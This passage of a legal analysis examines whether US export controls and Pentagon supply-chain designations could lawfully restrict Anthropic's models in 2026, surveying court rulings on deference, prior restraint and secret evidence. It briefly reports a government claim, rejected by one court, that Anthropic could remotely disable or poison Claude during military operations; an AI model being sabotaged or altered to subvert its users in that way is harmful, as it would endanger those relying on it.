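Rozenshtein separates three things the government might have meant to control. The first is the model's weights. They are the clearest example of "technology", but customers never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only the foreign employees who handle them, perhaps including people needed to fix the problem. The second is some of the model's answers, which might also be technology if they contain information necessary to build or use a controlled hacking tool. The third is any use of the running model, which is how Anthropic understood the order. Rozenshtein calls the government's authority "facially plausible" overall but doubts that remote use by itself is an export.

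Several BIS statements support the doubters. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that concluded that remote access to software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. All three were still on the BIS website in June, and companies had relied on them for years. Harvard Law Review's essay adds a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal anything. Someone who uses Fable over the internet sees its replies but not its weights, architecture or source code.

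Both analyses also mention the Remote Access Security Act or the gap it was meant to fill. The House passed this bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not go that far. This is weaker evidence, because Congress sometimes legislates only to remove doubt.

The government's best argument is distillation, in which someone sends a model a great many questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained of Chinese laboratories doing this. If a laboratory can copy most of what a model does this way, then access gives away something close to the model. The Harvard essay replies that a skilled programmer can also work backwards, with difficulty, from object code to source code, yet the regulations do not treat object code as a deemed export. This reply is persuasive for ordinary users, such as a lawyer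 in Toronto who asks Fable to tidy up a contract, because they are not extracting the model. It is less persuasive for accounts that send millions of queries, and BIS could have written an order aimed at those accounts.

The argument about answers has a similar problem, since Lutnick named the models and not any category of output. Mayer Brown notes that he did not identify which controlled items the models' information was supposedly necessary for. It also says that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulatory definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word was there by 1996, long before today's language models existed.

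Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, went further. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* quotes him as saying the letter "is so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". If he is right, Anthropic shut down far more than it had to, though a company facing criminal penalties has little reason to rely on that reading.

Some lawyers defended the order. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, a commentary by the export attorney Loveless, sets out the case that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist for. On this argument, if officials believe foreigners can unlock a cyberweapon, the cautious course is to stop the export first and argue about the technical details later. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean 2026),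 a law review article, also reads ECRA as authorising controls on commercial AI, though it treats open-source release as a complication. These are good arguments that Commerce may control dangerous AI technology, but neither shows that typing a question into a chatbot is an export.

### The missing process and the extra countries

Commerce can control a technology under Section 4817 only after an interagency process identifies it as emerging. Under the text on FindLaw, the agencies must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect American development, and whether controls would limit its spread. The process must also include notice and a period for public comment.

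In a letter published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick on 18 June whether his department had done any of this. They also asked what supported the finding about military intelligence, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, partly answered them at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he testified that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, because is-informed letters do not necessarily go through BIS's process for licence applications. He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and pointed to a testing centre elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

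Kessler may be right about licence applications, but section 4817 sets out a different process, which decides whether a technology is on the list at all. The government has some support in the text. The section allows "interim controls", such as telling a company that it now needs a licence, and it would be strange to invite public comment before sending an urgent private letter. The objectors can answer that interim controls still apply only to identified technology, so they cover the period before a full regulation and do not replace the identification. The objectors have the better reading, though a judge who thought the threat was urgent might disagree.

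The second provision, section 744.22, requires no such process. But it concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, and Lutnick applied it to Canadians, Britons and Anthropic's own engineers. The government could say that a Chinese intelligence officer can easily pose online as a Canadian, so a rule limited to China would be useless. That argument would justify strict identity checks, and perhaps a temporary worldwide halt while Anthropic set them up, but not the ban on foreign employees whose identity the company already knew.

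Neither provision authorises the whole order by itself. Section 4817 isn't limited to listed countries, but it requires a process that Commerce apparently skipped. Section 744.22 can apply immediately, but it requires a link to military intelligence in a listed country. A careful government lawyer would probably write the next letter under section 744.22 alone and limit it to users whom the company can't reliably identify.

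### Informational materials and the Berman Amendment

The administration could also have considered the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind the failed tariffs and the sanctions on North Korea. The Treasury already uses it to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia. But the Act's Berman Amendment bars a President from using these emergency powers to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" such as publications, films and artworks. Griffith relied on the amendment unsuccessfully after his talk in Pyongyang. The amendment did help TikTok in 2020, when two federal judges found that the restrictions on the app indirectly regulated the videos its users shared.

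The Harvard essay says that export law lacks this limit, which is true of most of ECRA. Commerce could restrict a document under those provisions even if the Treasury could not. But Commerce cited section 4817, the one section that incorporates the exemption. Under section 4817(b)(4), the Secretary "may not control under this subsection" any technology described in the part of the emergency powers act that contains the Berman Amendment. Section 744.22 has no such exception, which gives the government another reason to rely on it next time.

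Whether Fable is informational material is still arguable. The Treasury's requirement that the material already exist is awkward for both sides, because Fable's weights already existed but customers receive only its answers, which are generated on request. A developer who posts weights for anyone to download avoids this difficulty, so the Berman Amendment would protect open-weight release better than it protects a chatbot, if weights count as information at all.

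The government could also reply that the amendment doesn't protect some exports that an older export statute controlled for national security reasons. Congress repealed most of that statute in 2018, and it isn't clear what the amendment's reference to it now means.

### How closely a judge would look

Until recently, a court would often have accepted Commerce's reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. The Court wrote that deferring to an agency is "least appropriate" when the doubt concerns the scope of the agency's own power (quoted in Hyperdimensional's newsletter article *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI*). Whether remote access counts as an export is a question about the scope of Commerce's power.

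The 2026 tariff ruling also supports this view, since a judge could accept that Fable was dangerous and still ask whether "export" includes answering a question. The three justices who relied on the major questions doctrine would probably apply it to a power to switch off leading AI models worldwide. The comparison is imperfect because nobody doubts that Congress gave Commerce the power to control exports, and the disagreement is over what counts as an export.

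In *Loper Bright*, the Court also recognised that Congress sometimes gives agencies discretion, for instance by using words like "appropriate". Under section 4817, the Secretary must establish "appropriate controls", which helps Commerce defend its choice of how strict a control should be, but not its view of what counts as an export. Commerce might also ask courts to defer to its reading of "release" in its own regulations, as they still sometimes do. After *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), however, courts rarely defer to a new reading that takes people by surprise, and BIS had spent years telling companies something different.

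The greatest obstacle for challengers is that ECRA exempts Commerce's work from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which people sue federal agencies. The exemption removes that act's notice-and-comment requirement, though not the comment period that section 4817 requires. It also removes the act's rules on judicial review, including those that let people claim an agency acted arbitrarily or exceeded its powers. *Loper Bright* rested on those rules, so the government can argue that the decision does not apply.

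A challenger can still argue that an official acted *ultra vires*, meaning entirely outside their legal authority, but the test is hard to meet. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company claimed that ECRA did not let Commerce blacklist it over human rights abuses. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the company, holding that it had to show a plain violation of a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. In 2025 the Supreme Court called this kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate attempt with little chance of success.

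This changes which objections matter. The remote-access argument is probably the best reading of the law, but a judge might find the question too debatable for the order to be a plain violation. The sentence in section 4817 that begins "The Secretary may not control" is the sort of specific prohibition the test requires. The borrowed Berman Amendment, which commentators have mostly treated as a side issue, could therefore be the challengers' most useful argument against an order that relies on section 4817.

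The exemption also weakens the prediction that courts will decide these cases without ruling on free speech. It does not block constitutional claims, so a developer whose statutory claims face such a harsh test has a strong reason to plead the First Amendment first. Something similar happened in Karn's case, where the judge considered only his constitutional claims because Congress had barred review of the munitions list. A judge who hears the First Amendment claim might then read the statute narrowly to avoid deciding that claim, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Edler*.

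A developer could also publish, wait for a prosecution and argue in its defence that the statute does not cover what it did. The exemption would not matter then, because prosecutors must prove that the law forbids the conduct. *Edler* was also a prosecution. But the maximum penalty under ECRA is 20 years in prison, and few executives would want to risk that to test whether a weights file is an export.

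### The withdrawal and the Legion lawsuit

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June, after what Lutnick called "significant progress" in talks, he sent a letter allowing a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The letter left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his explanation that BIS had re-evaluated the "diversion risks". Customers began to regain access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

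The withdrawal came with conditions. According to Baran (2026), *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, tell the government about malicious use, and work with it on release protocols for current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company fell short or circumstances changed. The government thus gained a say in future releases that no statute clearly gives it. In July, Kessler told the House that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the voluntary testing scheme the President announced in June. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls that scheme voluntary in name only.

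The legal challenge came from Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that built its drafting and case-management software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, DC, asking a judge to set the order aside and calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Anthropic is not a party to the suit. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argues that the order exceeded both ECRA and the emergency powers act. Its complaint also raises the informational-materials exemption.

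Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and the court does not appear to have ruled on whether it was lawful. The government can argue that *Legion LegalTech v. United States* is now moot, because a judge can't usefully set aside an order that no longer exists. Legion has a good reply in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). There, the government took a man off the No Fly List and told the court that it would not put him back based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue, because the government had not shown that it would not do the same thing again. Lutnick's letter expressly left open the possibility of a new restriction. But Commerce tied any such restriction to Anthropic's future conduct, so a judge might wait to see whether one comes.

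## How much proof courts demand from the government

Legion's lawsuit may end before any judge examines why the government thought Fable was dangerous. If a judge does examine the reasons for a restriction, the result depends heavily on how much evidence the government must produce. Lawyers who expect deference rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* and *TikTok v. Garland*, in which the Supreme Court accepted the government's predictions of harm. Those who think the government cannot ban publication in advance rely on the Pentagon Papers ruling, in which the Court found such predictions insufficient.

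In 2026 two federal courts reviewed the same dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Both looked mainly at the same four-page memo, and they reached opposite results. The Pentagon had ordered Anthropic's Claude models off its systems and told contractors not to use them in Pentagon work, but it had not restricted what Anthropic could publish. The rulings still show what proof judges ask for when an official calls an AI model a security risk.

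### The dispute over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (formerly Secretary of Defense), ordered his officials to add the phrase "any lawful use" to every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply essential goods, to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement on 26 February.

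The next day, in a social media post, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He made the designation formal on 3 March under two procurement statutes. Anthropic challenged the designation under section 3252 of title 10 of the federal code before a trial judge in San Francisco, but had to challenge the one under section 4713 of title 41 in the D.C. Circuit. Officials took their reasons mainly from a memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract with Amodei.

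### What Judge Lin found in the record

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she agreed that judges owe the government deference on national security, then examined the evidence behind the designation piece by piece.

Michael mainly warned that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change how it behaved, in the middle of a military operation. Nothing in the record explained how. Anthropic's witnesses swore that the company cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once it is running on military systems, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it. The government offered no contrary evidence. It later told the court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and argued instead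 that Anthropic might poison a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin thought this left only the claim that officials no longer trusted the company.

Lin then compared the memo with what officials were doing at the time. Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act, which made sense only if Claude was essential to the military. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". In April, White House officials talked with Anthropic about working together on its new Mythos model. Lin concluded that none of this was consistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

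Anthropic claimed First Amendment retaliation. It had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government then had to prove that it *would* have acted the same way without the speech, not just that it *could* have. Lin found the motive in the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his reasons for calling it a threat.

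The designation also failed under section 3252. That statute concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a military system, which Lin read as covering covert acts and not an open refusal of contract terms. It also requires a reasoned finding that less intrusive measures are unavailable. Hegseth had written that none were available, but the record contained no discussion of alternatives. The government conceded that he had no statutory authority to forbid contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. Lin decided to set the designation aside and issue a permanent injunction, though the military remained free to choose another supplier.

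### What satisfied the D.C. Circuit

Four weeks later, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the designation under section 4713 by two votes to one. That statute covers "any person" who may sabotage an information system or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao, gave "manipulate" its neutral dictionary sense of skilfully arranging or controlling something, so a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the judges also said that questions involving "assessments of national security" call for "more deference". CCIA is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case.

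The D.C. Circuit's ruling did not depend on the discredited claim about a remote off switch. The court wrote that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". It also did not require Hegseth to study milder options in detail. Bot Mutiny's blog post on the opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), quotes the court as saying he could make "a clean break" and avoid a "granular inquiry" into how each contractor used Claude.

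Katsas and Rao, the D.C. Circuit majority, agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety, but they saw no causal link between that advocacy and the designation. In their view, the department excluded the company for refusing a contract term that officials considered essential. They also rejected Anthropic's complaint that it had received no warning. They thought any earlier mistake had done no harm, because the department had sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic had answered, and Hegseth had refused in June to change his mind.

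Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. It lists "manipulate" alongside verbs such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and she concluded that Congress was targeting intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking being labeled a national security threat.

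Her reading seems better. A company that openly declines to sell a service is not manipulating the customer's computers in any ordinary sense, and almost every software licence restricts what the buyer may do. The majority's strongest point is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, when an existing statute already used the word "adversary". That shows the law covers suppliers who are not foreign enemies, but not that it covers suppliers who merely refuse to provide a service.

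### How far the two rulings conflict

The difference in wording explains part of the split. The government told the D.C. Circuit in early September that the two designations were separate actions under different statutes, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The majority later wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

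But the judges also required different amounts of proof on the same facts. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Lin noted that Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and that Amodei told the department before the designation that he had no objection. Katsas and Rao thought it was enough that the episode left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The judges also disagreed about what follows from nobody being able to fully predict a language model. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. Lin thought a weakness that Claude shares with all its competitors could not justify singling out Anthropic.

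This last disagreement would also apply to a rule on publishing models. If courts treat unpredictability as reason enough to accept an official's fears, the government can use that argument against any model, and no developer can disprove it. If courts require officials to show something particular about the model, officials will need test results.

The chronology partly supports the D.C. Circuit on the speech claim. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public statement, and tied it to the contract term. But newspapers had been covering the dispute since January. The refusal of that term also cannot explain why the President barred civilian agencies from using Claude, or why Hegseth told contractors to drop Anthropic even for work unrelated to the military. Lin was reviewing all of those actions, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion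 from the department's supply chain.

Neither ruling would apply directly to a case about publication, because the government has more freedom to choose its suppliers than to regulate what the public may say. Lin held that the more lenient test for contractors' speech did not apply because officials had gone far beyond ending a contract, and the government's lawyer conceded that the test covers only contractual decisions. A developer challenging the weight rule would not have refused any contract term, so the government could not use the explanation that won it the case in Washington. The developer could not easily use Lin's reasoning about motive either, since a general rule passed by Congress rarely comes with angry posts about one company. An order aimed at a single developer, such as the June order against Anthropic, would be much easier to challenge on motive.

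Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the majority gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026) and that the decision conflicts with Lin's. Frazier argues that the legislative history undercuts the majority's reliance on a dictionary (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November. In California, the government had appealed Lin's March preliminary injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

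### Winning on the balance of harms

The government can also keep a restriction in force for years without proving that it is lawful. To have a rule suspended during a lawsuit, challengers must show that they will probably win, that they will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that the balance of harms and the public interest favour suspension. A judge can refuse because they have failed on one of these points, without deciding the others.

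*Defense Distributed v. Department of State* (2016) concerned a Texas company's gun files. In May 2013 the State Department told the company to take the files offline while officials decided whether the arms export rules covered them. The company complied and waited about two years for an answer. It sued in 2015, and a trial judge refused to let it post the files during the case.

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld that refusal by two votes to one. The majority expressly declined to consider whether the company's First Amendment claim was likely to succeed. It reasoned that files posted during the case would stay online even if the government later won, permanently damaging national security, while the company could still post them later if it won. The majority accepted that protecting constitutional rights is ordinarily the highest public interest, but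 thought the State Department's interest in national defence outweighed a temporary loss of those rights.

Judge Edith Jones dissented. She thought the department was imposing a prior restraint on lawful, unclassified technical information, and that the court could not weigh the harms properly while ignoring this. Her objection is strong because the harm to the company was the loss of a constitutional right, and a judge can't tell how serious that is without forming some opinion on whether the right exists. In 1976 the Supreme Court said that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is irreparable harm, so many judges treat a strong speech claim as nearly enough for an injunction.

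The full Fifth Circuit declined to rehear the case, and the government settled in 2018. By then the company had kept the files offline for five years, and no court had made a final ruling on whether the government could require that.

The majority's argument would apply to model weights at least as well as to gun files, because a developer cannot recall weights either. It resembles Judge Warren's "disparity of risk" in the hydrogen bomb case, but the government could use it more easily. In Warren's case the government sought the order and bore the burden, while under the weight rule the developer would have to ask for one. Delay would also harm the developer more than it harmed Defense Distributed, because models become outdated while its 2013 pistol design still works.

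The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly in April 2026 when it refused to suspend the designation of Anthropic. *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (Metz, 2026) reported that the judges accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm. They still refused because they did not want to manage the military's AI purchases during a war. Henderson, one of the three judges, concluded five months later that the designation was unlawful, but it had been in force all that time. The judges did speed up the case, hearing argument in May, and a developer with a model waiting for release would also want a faster schedule.

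The interim decision can also affect the final one. Lin suspended the government's actions in March, and the government complied without asking for an emergency stay. When it argued in August that a permanent injunction would endanger the country, she pointed out that the temporary one had been in force for more than five months and the government could not name any resulting harm. She could not have made that point if she had refused the first injunction.

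### Evidence that only the judge sees

The government filed the whole record Lin examined on the public docket, so Anthropic's engineers could read Michael's claim about backdoors and refute it. If the memo had been classified, a judge might have read, with nobody to contradict it, that a supplier could switch off the military's software in the middle of a battle.

American courts let the government rely on some secret evidence. When the State Department designates a foreign terrorist organisation, for example, it can show the D.C. Circuit classified material that the organisation never sees. But unless the government has a specific reason for urgency, the court requires it to tell the organisation what it plans, hand over the unclassified evidence, and let the organisation respond in writing before the decision becomes final. In 2014 the court applied a similar rule to Ralls, a Chinese-owned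 company that the President had ordered to give up wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. It did the same in August 2026 for Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had put on a list of Chinese military companies, saying it could not presume that an earlier chance to respond would have made no difference.

However, the D.C. Circuit only sent Hesai's case back to the Pentagon and left the company on the list in the meantime. Five weeks later, the court excused the missing notice in Anthropic's case because the company had since presented its objections without success. Officials could therefore act first, hear objections afterwards, and still have a fair chance of defending the result.

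The Ninth Circuit has asked for somewhat more. In a 2012 case about an Islamic charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen, it let the Treasury rely on classified evidence but said officials should reduce the resulting unfairness where they can, for instance by writing an unclassified summary or showing the material to a lawyer with a security clearance.

An AI developer would be better placed than a charity to respond to secret evidence, because it can run its own tests on the model. But it would need to know roughly what the government had tested. It could investigate a claim that "the model gave useful help with a nerve agent", but "classified testing revealed an unacceptable risk" would be too vague to check. A court could require a summary as specific as the first example without exposing the test questions, and an expert with a security clearance could check the details. In the TikTok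 case, the Supreme Court left open whether secret evidence can justify a restriction on speech.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

The government can lose even with a plausible security argument if the judge decides that officials made it up after they acted. The Supreme Court has given conflicting signals about how closely judges should examine the government's reasons, in two 5–4 rulings a year apart, both written by Chief Justice Roberts.

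In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld limits on travel to the United States from several mostly Muslim countries. The challengers cited the President's statements about banning Muslims. Chief Justice Roberts considered the statements but asked only whether the policy could reasonably rest on some reason other than hostility to a religion. He found that it could because several agencies had reviewed how well governments worldwide share information about travellers.

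*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned a plan to add a citizenship question to the census. The Commerce Secretary said he wanted the data to help the Justice Department enforce voting rights law. The evidence showed that he had decided on the question early in his term and then looked for another department to request it. Chief Justice Roberts called the explanation contrived and sent the matter back to the Commerce Department. He would have accepted the question if the Secretary had given an honest reason.

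Lin relied on the census ruling. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, Michael finished the supporting memo the following Monday, and the formal decision came a day later. Government lawyers cited a 2022 case in which the Supreme Court tolerated an official who plainly preferred one outcome from the start. Lin answered that the official in that case spent six weeks reconsidering. She also distinguished a recent Ninth Circuit ruling for the government because the only hostile remarks there were in talking points accompanying an executive order, while in Anthropic's case the orders themselves were hostile.

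The two Supreme Court rulings are fairly easy to reconcile. The travel case involved the admission of foreigners, where judges have long deferred to the President, and the administration had done a real review before issuing the final version of the policy. The census case was an ordinary challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act, with no claim about security. A restriction on publishing AI models would fall between them because it would involve national security but restrict Americans. The Court has never suggested that the lenient approach in *Hawaii* applies to domestic speech.

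A developer may not be able to rely on the census ruling to challenge an export order as a pretext, because that ruling depends on the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on judicial review, which do not apply to Commerce's export controls. The developer would have to argue retaliation under the First Amendment, as Anthropic did in its other claim before Lin, with some evidence that officials were punishing speech. An order that was merely foolish, or that protected a favoured competitor, would not count as retaliation.

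### How often the government wins

Legal scholars have counted these cases in several ways, and the answer changes with what they count.

Adam Winkler, a law professor at UCLA, tested the saying that strict scrutiny is "fatal in fact" by collecting the more than 450 published federal decisions that applied it from 1990 to 2003. His 2006 article *Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact* reports that the government's rule survived in 30% of them. Rules that burdened religion survived 59% of the time, and rules that restricted speech only 22%.

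Cass Sunstein's *Judging National Security Post-9/11* (2008) examined federal appeals court decisions after the September 2001 attacks in which people claimed that the government had violated their rights in the name of security, whatever legal test the judges applied. The judges ruled against the government about 15% of the time. Sunstein thought this was low, though too high to suggest that judges simply deferred. Judges appointed by Republican and Democratic presidents differed about as much as they do in other fields. That pattern is a poor guide to any single case, since Republican presidents appointed all three of the D.C. Circuit judges who split over Anthropic.

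Two other studies looked only at the Supreme Court. William Eskridge and Lauren Baer reviewed 1,014 cases from 1984 to 2006 in which an agency's reading of a statute was at issue. In about 1% of them, the justices used a special form of deference reserved for foreign affairs and national security, and the government won every time. In a 2005 article, Lee Epstein and three colleagues compared wartime decisions on civil rights and liberties since 1941 with similar peacetime ones. The Court ruled against rights claims more often during wars in cases unrelated to the war, but they found no such effect in cases about the war itself.

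A case about publishing AI models would belong in both Winkler's sample, where the government won 22% of the time, and Sunstein's, where it won about 85%. Winkler's figure is probably the better starting point for the data rule and the findings rule, which restrict speech because of its subject. Sunstein's fits better if a court treats weights as a tool and reviews the weight rule leniently. Both figures are rough guides, because Sunstein's cases were largely about detention, surveillance and similar powers, with few about publication, and both samples predate the 2010 *Holder* ruling, which made security-based limits on speech easier to defend.

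The counts also leave out cases that never produced a ruling. The government relaxed its encryption rules before the Ninth Circuit could rehear Bernstein's case, settled with Defense Distributed over its gun files, dropped the hydrogen bomb case on appeal, and withdrew the June order a week after Legion sued. Each time it avoided a ruling that might have gone against it, so its record in decided cases probably makes its legal position look stronger than it was. But the people it restricted still had to wait, from a few weeks to several years, before they could publish or use the material.

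## Secrecy agreements, gag orders and government requests

How much proof a judge demands also depends on who wants to speak. Neither the newspapers in the Pentagon Papers case nor the author of the hydrogen bomb article had promised the government anything. Courts give much less protection to people who signed a secrecy agreement or learned a secret through an official process. Until recently, most AI developers had little to do with the government. The largest have since signed testing agreements and shown officials their models before release, and in late 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly considering whether to require security clearances for some of their researchers.

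### Frank Snepp's promise

Frank Snepp joined the CIA in 1968 and agreed not to publish anything about the agency without its approval, during his employment or afterwards. He signed a similar promise when he left in 1976. He then published a book about the CIA in South Vietnam without submitting it for review, though he had led officials to believe he would. The government sued, and conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained nothing classified.

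In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against former CIA officer Frank Snepp without hearing argument. It gave the government all his profits from his book, which had already earned him about $60,000, and left in place an order to submit his future writing to the agency for review. The majority reasoned that he had broken his duty whether or not he revealed a secret, because the CIA knows better than any one officer what might expose a source. The agency's director had testified that some sources had stopped working with it and that foreign services had complained.

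The justices rejected Snepp's main argument, that the agreement was a prior restraint, in a footnote. They reasoned that he had signed voluntarily, that he did not claim duress, and that the agreement was a reasonable way to protect a vital interest. They added that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions on its employees without any agreement. Potter Stewart and Byron White, who had both voted for the newspapers in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, were in the majority.

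The agreement let the CIA review Snepp's book but did not give it a final veto. The justices wrote that if Snepp had submitted the book and the two sides had disagreed, the agency would have had to ask a court for an injunction. Justice Department lawyers, advising another agency on its own clearance rules, thought courts would often refuse to enforce such rules against information already disclosed, or against the personal opinions of employees who did not regularly see secrets.

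Lower courts have nevertheless read *Snepp* broadly. In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), five former officials challenged the prepublication review systems of the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence. One had waited 11 months for the CIA to finish reviewing his book. Another said that reviewers had cut material the government had already published. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and Maryland, agreed that they could sue because they had censored themselves, but upheld the systems as "a reasonable means of serving the government's compelling interest" in secrecy (quoted by the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University). The Knight Institute, which helped bring the lawsuit, says on its *Edgar v. Haines* page that millions of people are subject to these systems. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022.

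A reasonableness test is far easier for the government to meet than strict scrutiny, because officials don't have to show that a particular manuscript would do harm or that a less restrictive system would fail.

### Gag orders on companies that promised nothing

A national security letter lets the FBI demand customer records from a phone or internet company without a judge's approval. If a senior official certifies that disclosure may cause one of four harms listed in the statute, such as a danger to national security, the company may not tell anyone that it received the letter. The company usually has no secrecy agreement with the government.

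In the Second Circuit case *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey* (2008), government lawyers argued that *Snepp* covered companies that receive national security letters, because a company learns about the letter only by taking part in a government investigation. The judges answered that the company had no relevant dealings with the government before the letter arrived, and that its "participation" was entirely the government's doing. They accepted that judges will normally defer to the FBI's assessment of the danger, but required the government to describe the harm and show a substantial link between it and disclosure. They also suggested a timetable under which the company would have about ten days to object, the government 30 days to go to court, and the judge 60 days to decide.

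Congress rewrote the law on national security letters in 2015, and two companies, CREDO and CloudFlare, challenged the new version. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny because the gag singles out one subject, but upheld the gag (*In re National Security Letter*, 2017). Officials have to assess each recipient individually, find a reasonable likelihood of harm, and lift the gag when the reason for it ends. During the appeal, the FBI closed two of the investigations and let the companies disclose that they had received those letters. The trial court had found the government's certification for some 2013 letters insufficient, and the government abandoned its appeal on that point.

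Twitter fared worse under strict scrutiny. In April 2014 it sent the FBI a draft report giving the exact number of national security letters and foreign intelligence surveillance orders it had received in the second half of 2013. The law lets companies report such numbers only in bands that start at zero, such as 0 to 499, so a company cannot say that it has received none. The FBI redacted the figures. In March 2023, nearly nine years later, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and upheld the redactions in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland*. Twitter had asked for an even stricter test based on the Pentagon Papers ruling, but the judges held that circuit precedent ruled it out.

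The judges wrote that their analysis depended "principally" on classified statements that Twitter's lawyers never saw. Judge Lawrence VanDyke thought the public statements were enough. EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called the ruling "a new low in judicial deference". That criticism seems fair as to the reliance on secret evidence, which the Supreme Court avoided in the TikTok case.

The judges also refused Twitter the procedural safeguards that courts require of licensing schemes, such as making the censor go to court. They relied partly on *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), in which the Supreme Court held that once a grand jury had finished, Florida could not stop a witness from repeating what he knew before he testified. The Court left in place a ban on revealing what other witnesses had said. The judges thought Twitter's position was like that of a witness who wanted to reveal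 others' testimony, because it was "restrained only in speaking about information it received from the government". They rejected the Second Circuit's contrary reasoning.

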